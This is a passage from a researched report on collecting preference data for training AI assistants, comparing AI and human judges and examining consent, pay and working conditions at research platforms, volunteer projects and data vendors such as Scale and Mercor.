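Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but low in bias, while AI feedback is low in noise but biased. Combining repeated judgments reduces noise but not bias. If annotators each pick the better answer 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right about 84% of the time and a majority of nine about 95%. But a model that wrongly favours long answers will mostly repeat that mistake if asked nine times.

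Jin and colleagues' check illustrates the low noise in the models' judgments. The three students agreed with one another on 77% to 80% of the pairs, while any two of the six models agreed on 90% to 96%. A shared bias could also make the models consistent, but it was probably small on these questions, because the models agreed with each student about as often as the other students did, or more often.

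Models do worse when people's preferences are hard to guess. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tests whether AI judges can predict how people react to advertising inside a chatbot's answers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was the weakest judge at first, but after training on human comparisons it did significantly better than leading models without that training. The gain was larger for unlabeled advertisements, where the judge had to infer how they affected the reading experience.

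AI judges can also detect differences that people do not. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a test in which four models and a group of non-experts compared an assistant before and after training. By majority vote, the models preferred the trained version in 63.3% of cases and called 23.3% ties. People preferred it in 50.7% and called about 41% ties. Both groups favoured the trained version, but a developer who relied on the models alone would have overestimated how often users would notice an improvement. The test was small, and the paper treats it only as a rough check.

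Whether automated labels can match human ones may depend on the training method. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict which answer people would prefer. Four people compared the output of models trained on the probe's labels with that of models trained on 50,000 original labels from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They favored the probe's labels when the training method was IPO, but the original labels when it was DPO, a more common method that is also more sensitive to wrong labels.

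Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence that human work still adds something. They compared several ways of filtering the same pool of comparisons. Adding pairs filtered only by AI judges raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI judges similar examples that people had already labelled raised the score by 0.9 points more than AI filtering alone, so a few human labels can improve many AI ones.

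How annotators worked made a large difference. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they had notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain, and 3.2 points when they followed a full protocol and could use search engines and AI assistants, provided they made the final decision themselves. A developer who pays for quick impressions may therefore wrongly conclude that human judgment adds little.

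Academic studies often find that AI preference data performs about as well as human data, yet Lambert reports that frontier labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. This is possibly because human data gives them finer control over how a product behaves, though he notes that nobody has studied this. The labs do not publish their comparisons, so outsiders cannot tell how large the advantage is. NVIDIA's purchase of new preference data in 2026 is consistent with Lambert's report.

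### Sending only the hard comparisons to people

If AI judges handle easy comparisons well, a developer can keep human time for the hard ones. Lambert writes that recent research, which tests reasoning as well as chat, favours this division of labour. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find the hard comparisons without knowing the right answers in advance.

The researchers first had GPT-4o label every pair and trained a reward model on its labels. They then subtracted the reward model's score for the rejected answer in each pair from its score for the chosen one. A large positive gap means the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. A gap near zero or below it suggests a hard case or a mistake. When the gap was strongly negative, the researchers reversed the label. They sent the doubtful pairs just above that point to people. They then trained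 a new reward model on the AI labels that looked safest and on the human labels, which they repeated several times to give them more weight. After several rounds of this on a quarter of the data, they used the final reward model to label the whole dataset.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels matched human preferences 74.7% of the time. With human labels for 6% of the dataset, the reward model reached 89.6%. On TL;DR, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. The researchers then trained assistants on each kind of data and measured how often their answers beat those of a model trained only on demonstrations:

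| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, plus human labels for doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The targeted labels even outperformed the fully human ones, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their method removing noisy labels. Human corrections were still essential. Without them, the same procedure raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.7% over five rounds.

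These figures are encouraging, but a new project may not match them. The human corrections came from labels already in the datasets, so the experiment did not test how well new annotators would handle only difficult pairs. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the final answers.

A simpler way to find doubtful cases is to look for disagreement among AI judges. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) applies three of them to corrections of grammatical errors. Four people then judged 50 pairs on which the models had agreed and 50 on which they had split two to one. Where the people reached a consensus, the unanimous labels matched it in 77.4% of cases and the split labels in 57.9%, little better than chance. Split votes are therefore worth sending to people. But almost a quarter of the unanimous labels also differed from the human consensus, so a developer should send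 a random sample of those as well.

*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed budget for human judgments between asking people for the correct answer and asking them which of two AI outputs is better. The method learns the division from the data, and its estimates provably approach the best possible precision as the dataset grows.

If having people judge 6% to 7% of comparisons were enough elsewhere, they would judge about 2,400 to 2,800 for a dataset the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, and 85,000 to 99,000 for one the size of Llama 2's. These would take more effort than average, because routing leaves people with more of the close comparisons. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted the annotators' choice 81% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but 55% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. A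 rate per comparison that was fair for a mixture of easy and hard pairs could fall below a living wage once the easy ones are removed.

### Whether AI feedback makes full consent easier

On the optimistic view, AI feedback makes full consent easy because so few people are needed. Collecting three human ratings for each of 2,800 comparisons takes 8,400 ratings. Forty people, as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, could do this with 210 ratings each. A developer can explain a project in person, record all hours worked and act on withdrawal requests far more easily with forty people than with the thousands who worked on HelpSteer3-Preference.

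This argument applies to the people who judge responses, but not to those who write prompts. InstructGPT's ranking prompts came from about 5,000 customers, and AI judging would not have reduced that number. A developer can solve this problem separately, though, by having annotators write their own prompts, as Meta did, or by commissioning a few thousand and using a model to generate more from them, as in *ALMA*. The optimists are largely right about the label-level and dataset-level claims.

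Critics can reply that AI feedback still relies on unconsented work, which now goes into training the judge model. For example, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a text reward model that other researchers trained without any annotators. They treated the real continuation of each web passage as the preferred answer and continuations of other passages as the rejected ones, so the people who wrote those pages did the annotators' job without knowing it. Similarly, Chalkidis notes that Anthropic first trained its early reward models on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, with users' up-votes as the preference signal.

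The critics are right about the model-level claim, but going back to human judges would not make that claim true, because a model still writes the answers. If the same model writes and judges the answers, AI feedback adds no new authors. A different judge, such as GPT-4, adds the people who wrote its pretraining text and everyone who helped align it. Outside developers cannot trace either group when the judge is a closed commercial model.

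A developer could avoid this by training its own judge on comparisons from consenting, fairly paid annotators. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) builds on a 2025 experiment in which a weak model learned from a labelled part of a dataset and then labelled the rest. A stronger model trained on the weak model's labels sometimes matched or outperformed one trained on human labels. Together with the result for Qwen3-8B on advertising, this suggests that a judge can be small if it learns from good human examples.

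The model-level claim also requires the judge's base model to be built from permitted text. The Comma models are the obvious candidates, but they perform at about the level of Llama 2, and Lambert writes that models of that generation were not reliable enough to supervise training data. Until better models are built from permitted text, a developer who wants to make the model-level claim will probably need more human judgments than its competitors.

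## Recruiting people directly: research platforms and volunteers

A developer that wants to know exactly what contributors agreed to and earned can recruit them itself, by hiring people through an online platform or asking for volunteers. It then does the work a vendor would otherwise do, such as finding suitable people, answering their questions and keeping the website running.

### PRISM: an hour each from 1,500 people

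The best-documented case of paid recruitment is PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people between 22 November and 22 December 2023 through Prolific, a platform that researchers use to find participants for online studies. Participants first completed a survey about themselves and how they thought a chatbot should behave. The team then asked them to hold six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something that people around them disagreed about.

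Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model continued the conversation and offered two answers at each turn. PRISM collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers this way. Participants wrote all the prompts, so PRISM avoids the problem HelpSteer3-Preference has with prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat. The consent form disclosed that the data would be released for research, but it didn't mention that developers could train models on it.

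Kirk and colleagues paid participants £9 an hour and put the total cost at about £14,850, which is £9.90 per person or 22p per rated answer. This is cheap compared with the dollar or more that a human comparison often costs. One reason is that the answers were short, averaging 89 words, and participants gave their own opinions without having to follow guidelines or check facts. The estimate also appears to cover only participants' pay, not the platform's fee or the researchers' time, some of which went on an interface that came under two cyberattacks during the month.

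PRISM probably did not meet the fair pay standard for everyone. The task took 70 minutes on average, but £9.90 covers only 66 minutes at the advertised rate of £9 an hour. If everyone received £9.90, the effective pay was about £8.50 an hour. People who left partway through a stage got nothing for that stage. In Britain, where 340 participants lived, even £9 an hour was below the legal minimum for employees aged 23 and over, which was then £10.42. That minimum does not cover people who take part in studies on Prolific, so the rate was legal, but it was not a living wage. In South Africa, where 86 participants lived, £9 an hour was several times the legal minimum.

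The rate has not kept up with prices since then. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports paying 23,404 Prolific participants in Britain and the United States £9 an hour, which it still describes as the recommended rate. Direct recruitment can reach far more people than most preference datasets need. But a developer who wants to pay a living wage has to work out the rate for each country and pay more than the platform recommends where its rate is too low.

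### Who can be reached through a platform

About two-thirds of the 111,572 fluent English speakers on Prolific lived in the United States or Britain. To get a wider range of people, Kirk and colleagues set up 33 studies, nearly all limited to one country each. In the United States and Britain, they used samples matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they offered at most 100 places per country and balanced men and women where they could. They also required participants to have been born in the country where they lived, to keep the sample from filling up with expatriates.

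The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38, but nearly half lived in the United States or Britain, 65% were white and 59% had a university degree. None lived in India, Nigeria, Kenya or the Philippines, and every eligible person in Africa lived in South Africa. Prolific could not have supplied the Indian and Egyptian programmers who judged answers for HelpSteer3-Preference.

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether it matters who gives the feedback. They repeatedly drew groups of 10 to 100 participants, found the model each group rated highest, and calculated how well that model would suit other people. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the wider population liked less. Groups drawn from only one part of the population tended to choose models that suited everyone else less well. For example, groups of 100 white participants chose models that did well on average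 across the population but worse among people who were not white.

### Anthropic's small workforce

Anthropic relied on far fewer people for HH-RLHF, its 2022 dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, began by recruiting only US workers with the "Masters" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older crowdsourcing platform. About 20 of them produced some 80% of the data. The researchers read their conversations, kept the people who wrote well, and hired others through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. A core group of around 30 then received the most important tasks, while a larger group from MTurk mainly did red-teaming.

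The finished dataset has about 162,000 comparisons. If 20 people made 80% of them, each made about 6,500 on average. Having a small core group makes fair pay easier to deliver, because the researchers talked to these workers every day on Slack. At one point the workers reported that a new version of the assistant was slow to answer. MTurk pays by the task, so the delay was reducing their hourly earnings. Anthropic raised the rate, and it also paid bonuses to workers who ran into technical problems. Bai and colleagues write that they tried to pay everyone significantly more than California's minimum wage, but they do not publish the rates or the hours worked.

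The form of payment affected how people worked. Upwork freelancers, whom Anthropic could pay by the hour, made up about half of the core group but supplied only 15% to 20% of its comparisons in a typical week. MTurk workers chose to do more tasks and had a reason to finish each conversation quickly. Bai and colleagues found that hourly pay made it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations. Hourly pay also protects workers when a task takes longer than expected, so a developer who wants to pay fairly should prefer it and accept that the data will arrive more slowly.

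Anthropic told workers on the red-teaming task that the project was confidential and that they should not share any details. A company may have good reasons for this, but a worker who obeys cannot compare pay with others or ask someone outside for advice. Anthropic also gave the core group a list of prompt ideas, one of which was to copy text from the internet, such as a Reddit post or a Wikipedia article, and ask the assistant to rewrite or summarise it. The people who wrote that text had not agreed to contribute to the dataset. A developer who wants to make the dataset-level claim has to tell contributors to use only their own writing or text they have permission to share.

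MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, falls between these two approaches. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 189 people recruited through Prolific compared about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four people judging each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) puts the number of annotators at 227 and adds that two of the four had a graduate degree in a relevant field, while the other two were ordinary crowdworkers. Research platforms can therefore supply some specialists as well as members of the public.

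| Dataset | Platform | People | Average per person | Who wrote the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Prolific | 1,500 | 46 rated answers | The participants |
| MultiPref | Prolific | 189 | About 225 comparisons | Mostly chatbot users |
| HH-RLHF | MTurk and Upwork | About 20 for most of the data | About 6,500 comparisons | The workers, sometimes with copied text |

A small, steady workforce like Anthropic's makes consent and pay easier to manage, but it trains the assistant on the preferences of very few people. All of Anthropic's workers lived in the United States, and none of the 28 core workers who answered a survey was over 54. A developer could use a steady team for factual and technical comparisons, and a broad paid sample like PRISM's for questions where people's values differ.

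### Rules on pay and rejected work

Prolific gives workers more protection than MTurk does. When PRISM recruited its participants, Prolific required pay of at least £6 an hour, while MTurk clients could offer as little as a cent for a task, however long it took. Prolific also limits the grounds on which researchers can reject work, and participants can challenge a rejection. MTurk clients have much more freedom to reject work and pay nothing for it. A rejection can also exclude the worker from future jobs, because many clients admit only people with a high approval rate. MTurk's Masters qualification restricts access further, and many workers consider it biased and a poor guide to quality.

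A client can pay more than either platform's rules require, so its own policy can affect earnings more than the choice of platform does. If Anthropic kept to its aim of paying well above California's minimum wage, its workers on MTurk earned more than PRISM's participants did on Prolific.

### OpenAssistant's volunteers

OpenAssistant set out in January 2023 to build an open alternative to ChatGPT with volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people contributed 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. The website divided the work into short tasks. Volunteers could write an opening prompt, continue a conversation as the user or the assistant, label a message, or rank replies. They knew they were contributing to a public dataset, and they could choose to have their names listed.

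Volunteers earned points and places on leaderboards instead of money. Writing the assistant's replies took the most effort and often required some research, so it earned more points than writing a prompt. A reply also gained points if other people ranked it highly and lost points if they marked it as spam. These incentives did not fully direct volunteers to the work the dataset needed. Volunteers wrote so many prompts that the project had to hold a lottery to decide which ones to continue. When it released the dataset, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations consisted of a single prompt still waiting to be drawn.

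People wrote about 95% of the messages, including most of the assistant's replies. OpenAssistant therefore depends much less on other models than datasets with generated answers do, although Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some volunteers may have used automated tools. Using human-written replies helps the model-level claim, but it made the rankings less useful for training because volunteers weren't ranking the model's own answers. Reinforcement learning did not improve OpenAssistant's models as consistently as it had improved InstructGPT. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that ranking human-written replies was part of the reason, and planned to collect rankings of their own model's answers.

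The volunteers came largely from the open-source machine learning community. English dominated the dataset, and Spanish came second because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning had publicised the project. Kilcher and colleagues report that 89.1% of annotators identified as male and that their median age was 26. These figures appear to come from a survey on the project's Discord chat server. Only 270 people answered it, about 2% of the volunteers, and active members were more likely to see it. The true proportions may differ, but the sample would have to be very unusual to hide an even balance of men and women. A small number of enthusiasts also did a large share of the work, so their tastes count for more in the dataset.

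The project lasted less than a year. Its founder, Yannic Kilcher, announced its closure in a video on 24 October 2023. According to Willison's summary in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, the team considered the project a success because others had used the data for training, but could no longer justify the effort of running the website and moderating contributions. The project's own page, Open Assistant, directs visitors to the final dataset, oasst2. Even with unpaid contributors, the dataset took continuing work to run, and a developer who needs new comparisons for every model would have to keep doing that work for as long as it kept training.

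### Aya and Dolly

Aya, a project of the AI company Cohere's research arm, used volunteers to collect data that would have been hard to get from paid platforms. About 3,000 people in 119 countries took part, and fluent speakers wrote or edited about 204,000 prompts with answers in 65 languages. PRISM also had participants from many countries, but 99% of its text is in English. When a language has few speakers on any commercial platform, volunteers may be the only people a developer can find quickly.

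Cohere released the Aya dataset in 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use it, including commercially, but it licensed its later Aya models for non-commercial use only. A volunteer could build a business on the data but needed Cohere's permission to build one on those models. Anyone recruiting volunteers should tell them in advance whether the resulting models will be as open as the dataset.

In March and April 2023, the American software company Databricks asked its employees to write demonstrations for its model Dolly, and offered prizes to the top 20 contributors. More than 5,000 employees wrote about 15,000 prompts and answers. Databricks told them not to use chatbots to write the answers or to copy from websites other than Wikipedia. It then released the dataset for anyone to use.

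Employees' work can count as fairly paid if they do it during working hours on a living wage or better, but evening work for the chance of a prize is unpaid overtime. Consent is harder to judge, because employees may worry about refusing a request from the company. This risk seems small when the company asks thousands of people for three examples each, and greater when a manager asks a team of ten. Recruiting employees suits demonstrations better than comparisons, since few companies have enough staff to judge answers for every new model, and a software company's employees don't represent the public.

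### People who vote while using a chatbot

Visitors come to LMArena, now called Arena, to ask their own questions, and they also vote on the answers. The site tells them that it shares their conversations with the companies whose models they use and may make those conversations public. In return, they can use leading models for free, but this access is not a wage, just as it wasn't for WildChat's users.

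Arena began as a university research project and became a company in 2025. It raised $100 million from investors that year and sells evaluation services to AI developers. Voters get no share of this income. Developers also benefit from the votes, because they learn what people like and can advertise a high ranking. Each voter contributes very little, under three votes on average in figures from January 2024, but the company's product depends on their combined work.

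Other chatbots collect judgments during ordinary use. Lambert describes how ChatGPT has shown users two answers and asked which they prefer, and how the image generator Midjourney trains on which of several pictures its users select. Some developers train future models on these choices, while others only use them to compare versions, so a user who clicks on the better answer may not know which will happen. Choices used only for comparison still influence how the assistant behaves if they determine which version the developer releases. Ziems and colleagues observe that most users have little control over how developers design these systems.

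Arena's voters may also want different things from other people. When Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to both datasets, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena, and some small open models did significantly better. This is probably partly because Arena's users often ask for help with programming and other tasks, while PRISM's participants mostly discussed values and controversies. The comparison can't separate the effect of subject matter from the effect of who took part.

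### Whether unpaid work can be fair

Defenders of volunteer projects can point to Wikipedia, whose editors work without pay on something everyone can use. Few people think this wrongs the editors. An open dataset offers contributors a similar exchange. They can inspect the result, train their own models on it and see it used by researchers who could never afford to buy such data. More than 95% of respondents to OpenAssistant's survey were glad to have contributed, although unhappy volunteers had probably left before the survey went out.

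Critics can reply that an open licence gives everyone the same rights but not the same ability to profit from them. NVIDIA, one of the world's richest companies, used OpenAssistant's conversations to train a model that it used in building HelpSteer2. The volunteers had agreed to a public dataset, and the licence allowed this use. They completed over 625,000 tasks. If each took three minutes on average, they did 31,250 hours of unpaid work, worth about $470,000 at $15 an hour. That is close to the figure of about $500,000 that Lambert gives for a smaller preference data contract.

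The critics also object that unpaid projects attract an unrepresentative group, because many people have neither the free time nor a connection to the communities where such projects recruit. The evidence supports this, though it does not isolate the effect of pay. Women made up 48% of PRISM's participants, partly because the researchers balanced the samples. Among the Anthropic workers who answered its surveys, women made up 46% of the core group and 52% of the larger group, and Bai and colleagues mention no quota. At OpenAssistant, at most about 11% of annotators were women. Asking for free work in an online community of programmers makes a representative dataset very unlikely, though paying people does not guarantee one.

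Pay does not settle every question of fairness either. Kirk and colleagues call the participation of their own paid contributors "thin" because they had no power to change the models they discussed and no guaranteed share of any profits. Volunteers could in principle get a better deal if they jointly owned the dataset and could vote on its licence. Neither an open licence nor a place on a leaderboard gives them that control.

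A contributor-owned project could let researchers use the data for free and charge companies for commercial use. The income could pay for servers and moderators, expenses that helped end OpenAssistant, and any surplus could go to contributors. But the dataset would no longer be open in the usual sense, and some volunteers might lose interest in a project that sells their work. A share of uncertain future income would also not be a living wage for the hours already worked.

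Unpaid work can therefore be fair when people give it freely to a project whose benefits they share, and know that companies may profit from it. But data from unpaid work does not support even the label-level claim, so a developer that uses it should report the volunteers' share of the dataset separately. To make the full claim, the developer has to pay the volunteers for their hours or leave out their contributions. Where a few enthusiasts do most of the work, as at OpenAssistant, the developer could hire them and lose relatively little by leaving out the other contributions.

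## Buying data from vendors: contracts and working conditions

Buying from a data vendor spares a developer most of the work of a project like PRISM and gives it access to people whom research platforms rarely reach. But the developer no longer sees what contributors earn. It knows what it pays per comparison or per hour, while the vendor decides how much of that goes to contributors and which of their hours are paid.

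### How a purchase works

Finding a vendor can be difficult. Lambert compares it to getting NVIDIA's newest chips, because demand exceeds supply and connections help. In his 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, he adds that vendors favour well-known buyers with big budgets. Some give these customers a discount on the first batches, while a new team may have to wait. Buyers need to book annotators for popular subjects such as mathematics and programming weeks ahead. They cannot easily postpone the work, because the vendor has scheduled the same people for other clients.

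Vendor contracts usually ban open release, so a buyer who wants to publish the data has to get that ban removed before signing. The buyer should also check what the vendor tells annotators about how their work will be used. If the annotators agreed only to let one client use it, publication would need their consent as well as the vendor's. Lambert's former team at Hugging Face commissioned data in this way for the public dataset No Robots.

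After signing a contract, the buyer and vendor agree on written instructions for what annotators should prioritise and how they should handle awkward cases. Outsiders don't normally see these documents. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 and later deleted them, though Lambert recovered a copy and keeps it online. The secrecy makes pay harder to check, because without the instructions nobody outside the project can estimate how long a careful annotator needs for a task. A rate of $2 per comparison could therefore be generous or far too low.

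The weekly batches start small and grow. The buyer uses the first ones to check whether annotators have understood the task. Suppose a buyer wants short answers to simple questions, but annotators in the first batch consistently choose longer ones. The buyer adds a rule about length with an example, discards most of the batch, and checks the next one a week later.

Calibration doesn't always lead to useful data. Lambert's team received comparisons over six weeks and hoped they would be improving its model by the fourth or fifth week. The team wasn't prepared well enough to turn the comparisons into better results, but deliveries continued, so annotators spent the last weeks comparing answers from models the team had little confidence in.

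For annotators, calibration means that the rules keep changing. An AI fact checker in Florida told the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a trade union, that instructions often went through three or four revisions in quick succession, which wasted hundreds of hours, some of them unpaid (*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 2025). The worker guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of poor or unusable work. This is one person's estimate, but it fits Lambert's account of early batches that buyers mostly throw out. Buyers who revise the instructions should expect to pay annotators for time spent reading the new version.

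Lambert has heard several times of data companies that delivered what they owed only after the buyer threatened legal or financial action. He also reports that vendors have advertised companies he works with as customers when those companies had never bought from them. His evidence is anecdotal, but few other buyers discuss their contracts publicly.

A buyer can protect itself by paying in stages, as usable data arrives. But if the vendor pays annotators only for the batches the buyer accepts, people who followed the instructions correctly could lose their wages because the two companies disagree about quality. A fair contract lets the buyer reject data but still requires the vendor to pay annotators for the hours they spent on it.

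### Mercor and its customers

Mercor, an American company founded in 2023, recruits contractors who teach AI models to give better answers. The Information, citing the company's financial documents, reports that its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, estimates that Mercor reached $3 billion in annualised gross revenue by the end of October. That is $250 million a month, compared with an average of $102 million in the first half of the year. The half-year total is more reliable because Sacra's figure is an estimate that projects a short period over a whole year.

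Gross revenue is everything that customers spend, including the money that the vendor passes on to contractors. If a vendor passed on two-thirds, $614 million in revenue would mean about $409 million in contractors' earnings, and a contractor would earn $60 for an hour billed to the client at $90. A high share is a good sign, but it doesn't show whether any particular person earned a living wage, because total earnings combine specialists' pay with that of people on much lower rates and don't reflect how many hours went unpaid.

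About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hornstein points out in *Venture’s AI Fever Goes Nuclear* that this concentration is a risk to Mercor's business. It is also a risk to contractors, because the vendor may have no other work for people with their skills if one laboratory drops a project. But it gives a few customers the power to improve conditions. A vendor this dependent on them would find it hard to refuse requests for proof of pay, or for better care of contractors' personal data, over which Mercor faces lawsuits.

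### What annotators in the United States report

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* contains some of the most detailed evidence on American data workers. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), a branch of the CWA, produced it with the campaign group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

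The organisers tested the survey on union members, posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. Many respondents rated search results or moderated content and did not produce alignment data. The percentages come from only 160 people and may not hold for the industry. The survey is more reliable as evidence of how unpaid work can push actual pay below the advertised wage, because people at different vendors described the same kinds of unpaid work.

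Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly for food and health care. About 22% had been homeless because they could not afford to move or could not find affordable housing.

Unpaid waiting time lowers workers' effective hourly pay. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for this time. Someone who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours earns $435 a week. Three additional hours of unpaid waiting would reduce their effective pay to $13.59 an hour, and eight would reduce it to $11.76. Only 22 respondents had ever calculated their own effective pay, and 73% of them believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period.

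Qualification tests were unpaid for 53% of respondents, and training was unpaid for 26%. One worker who had used several platforms, including Scale's Outlier, described passing an unpaid test and then getting no work. A rater in Ohio said employers "suggest" training rather than require it so that they do not have to pay for it.

Time limits can also leave people unpaid for work they have done. More than two-thirds of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and over half of these said the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker gave the example of a five-minute estimate for checking a video that may last three hours. If the check takes ten minutes, the worker is paid for five. On one Outlier project, workers had two hours to make a model fail. According to a former worker, anyone who had not succeeded by then received nothing, so a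 model that was harder to break would leave more testers unpaid.

Vendors can also cut workers off from work and from money they have already earned. About 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One Outlier worker regained access after three months when a manager intervened, and concluded that an automated system had flagged the account without good reason. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes another Outlier worker, whose account the company suspended for breaching its policy. The worker had earned about $20 to $30 by then and was never paid. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions about wage theft.

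Median hourly pay was $21.00 for full-time employees, $20.50 for independent contractors and $14.60 for part-time employees. The contractors' rate is less attractive than it looks because 56% of them had unpaid training, compared with 10% of full-time employees, and they lack the legal right to a minimum wage and overtime. Part-time employees had those rights but reported the lowest wages, so a buyer cannot assume that employee status brings a living wage.

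Long supply chains make differences in employment terms hard to see from outside. GlobalLogic, which supplies workers for Google's projects, employs some people directly and hires others through at least seven staffing firms. Temporary staff at those firms get no paid holidays, and their contractors get no paid time off, including sick leave. Two people can therefore do the same task for the same client on different terms. A promise that covers only the main vendor's direct employees would exclude many of the people doing the work.

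Vendors defend the work as flexible. A Scale spokesperson told Gazetteer SF that the company was proud to offer flexible opportunities and that contributors' feedback was overwhelmingly positive. Many survey respondents also valued flexibility. A third reported a disability, and several said that illness or caring for a child ruled out ordinary employment. They wanted to keep the work but with better pay and conditions. Flexible work does not have to be poorly paid, but it can be. A Telus worker in Virginia who set their own schedule worked eight hours a day at $14 an hour and was still below the poverty line.

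### Annotators in Kenya and contractors with advanced degrees

Kenyan annotators often do similar work for American companies but cannot rely on American wage law. The Communications Workers of America cite research that found low wages and traumatising conditions among workers in Kenya, India, Venezuela and the Philippines. Gazetteer SF notes a history of low pay among Scale's contractors in Kenya and the Philippines.

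Kenyan data workers have formed the Data Labelers Association to press for better pay and treatment. Such a group could help a buyer check working conditions. Annotators may be afraid to complain to the vendor that decides whether they get another task, and an auditor who meets only people chosen by the vendor is unlikely to hear about serious problems. An association can collect complaints without revealing who made them, and can put an auditor in touch with former workers, who no longer appear on the payroll.

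Annotators with advanced degrees may earn much more per hour, but their work can stop just as suddenly. A worker with a PhD told the Communications Workers of America that a vendor had advertised for experts in particular areas of biology but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees. The worker said that many people who had been promised raises were among the first to lose their jobs, and saw no connection between how well people did and who stayed. Another contractor recalled a manager telling raters to work faster or lose their jobs, because the vendor had not yet secured the project from Google.

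The purchase cycle helps to explain this insecurity. If a buyer ends a six-week contract after three weeks, the vendor has no client to pay for the remaining hours. A specialist who turned down other work to take the project loses half of the expected income, however good the hourly rate was. The arrangement may still meet the fair pay standard, which counts only hours worked, but it affects consent because people who know that a vendor can drop them overnight are less free to question new terms or refuse an unpleasant task. Buyers who want the right to cancel early can guarantee contractors a notice period in return.

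### Scale's stated policies and the lawsuits

NVIDIA bought most of the judgments in its HelpSteer datasets from Scale, the vendor that cites the Anker methodology. In their ethics statement for HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues also write that Scale considers skill and regional living costs when setting pay, and shows its rates on the platform. They say it has specialists review pay disputes and runs a hotline for anonymous complaints.

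When that paper appeared in 2025, Scale was already facing a lawsuit over pay. Steve McKinney, a former Scale worker, filed a class action in San Francisco in December 2024 against Scale, the staffing firm HireArt and several executives. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), McKinney alleged that Scale attracted workers by promising $25 to $40 an hour, then used an algorithm to reduce or refuse payment when a project ran over its time limit. He also alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and moved people to lower-paid projects without notice. He claimed that Scale had wrongly classified these workers as independent contractors when they were entitled to employees' rights.

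Scale denied liability but agreed to settle for $12.5 million. The San Francisco Superior Court has granted preliminary approval, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees. This means a judge found the deal reasonable enough to put to the class members, who can object before the court decides whether to make it final. The class consists of everyone who worked as a contributor for Scale or Smart Ecosystem, or through HireArt, while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026.

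The case settled before trial, so the court has not decided whether Scale docked anyone's pay unlawfully or whether its contributors were employees. The settlement amount is a weak guide to workers' lost pay, because both sides were also weighing the cost and risk of a trial. If 10,000 people shared the fund equally, for example, each would get $1,250 before legal fees, or about 76 hours' pay at California's 2025 minimum wage of $16.50 an hour.

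The class period covers the years when Scale's annotators worked on all three HelpSteer datasets, so any Californians among them are probably in the class. That does not prove that Scale underpaid people on NVIDIA's projects, and only records of pay and hours could show whether it did. But NVIDIA's statement and McKinney's complaint can both be accurate, because a vendor can set a rate above the living wage and still pay nothing for the time after a task expires.

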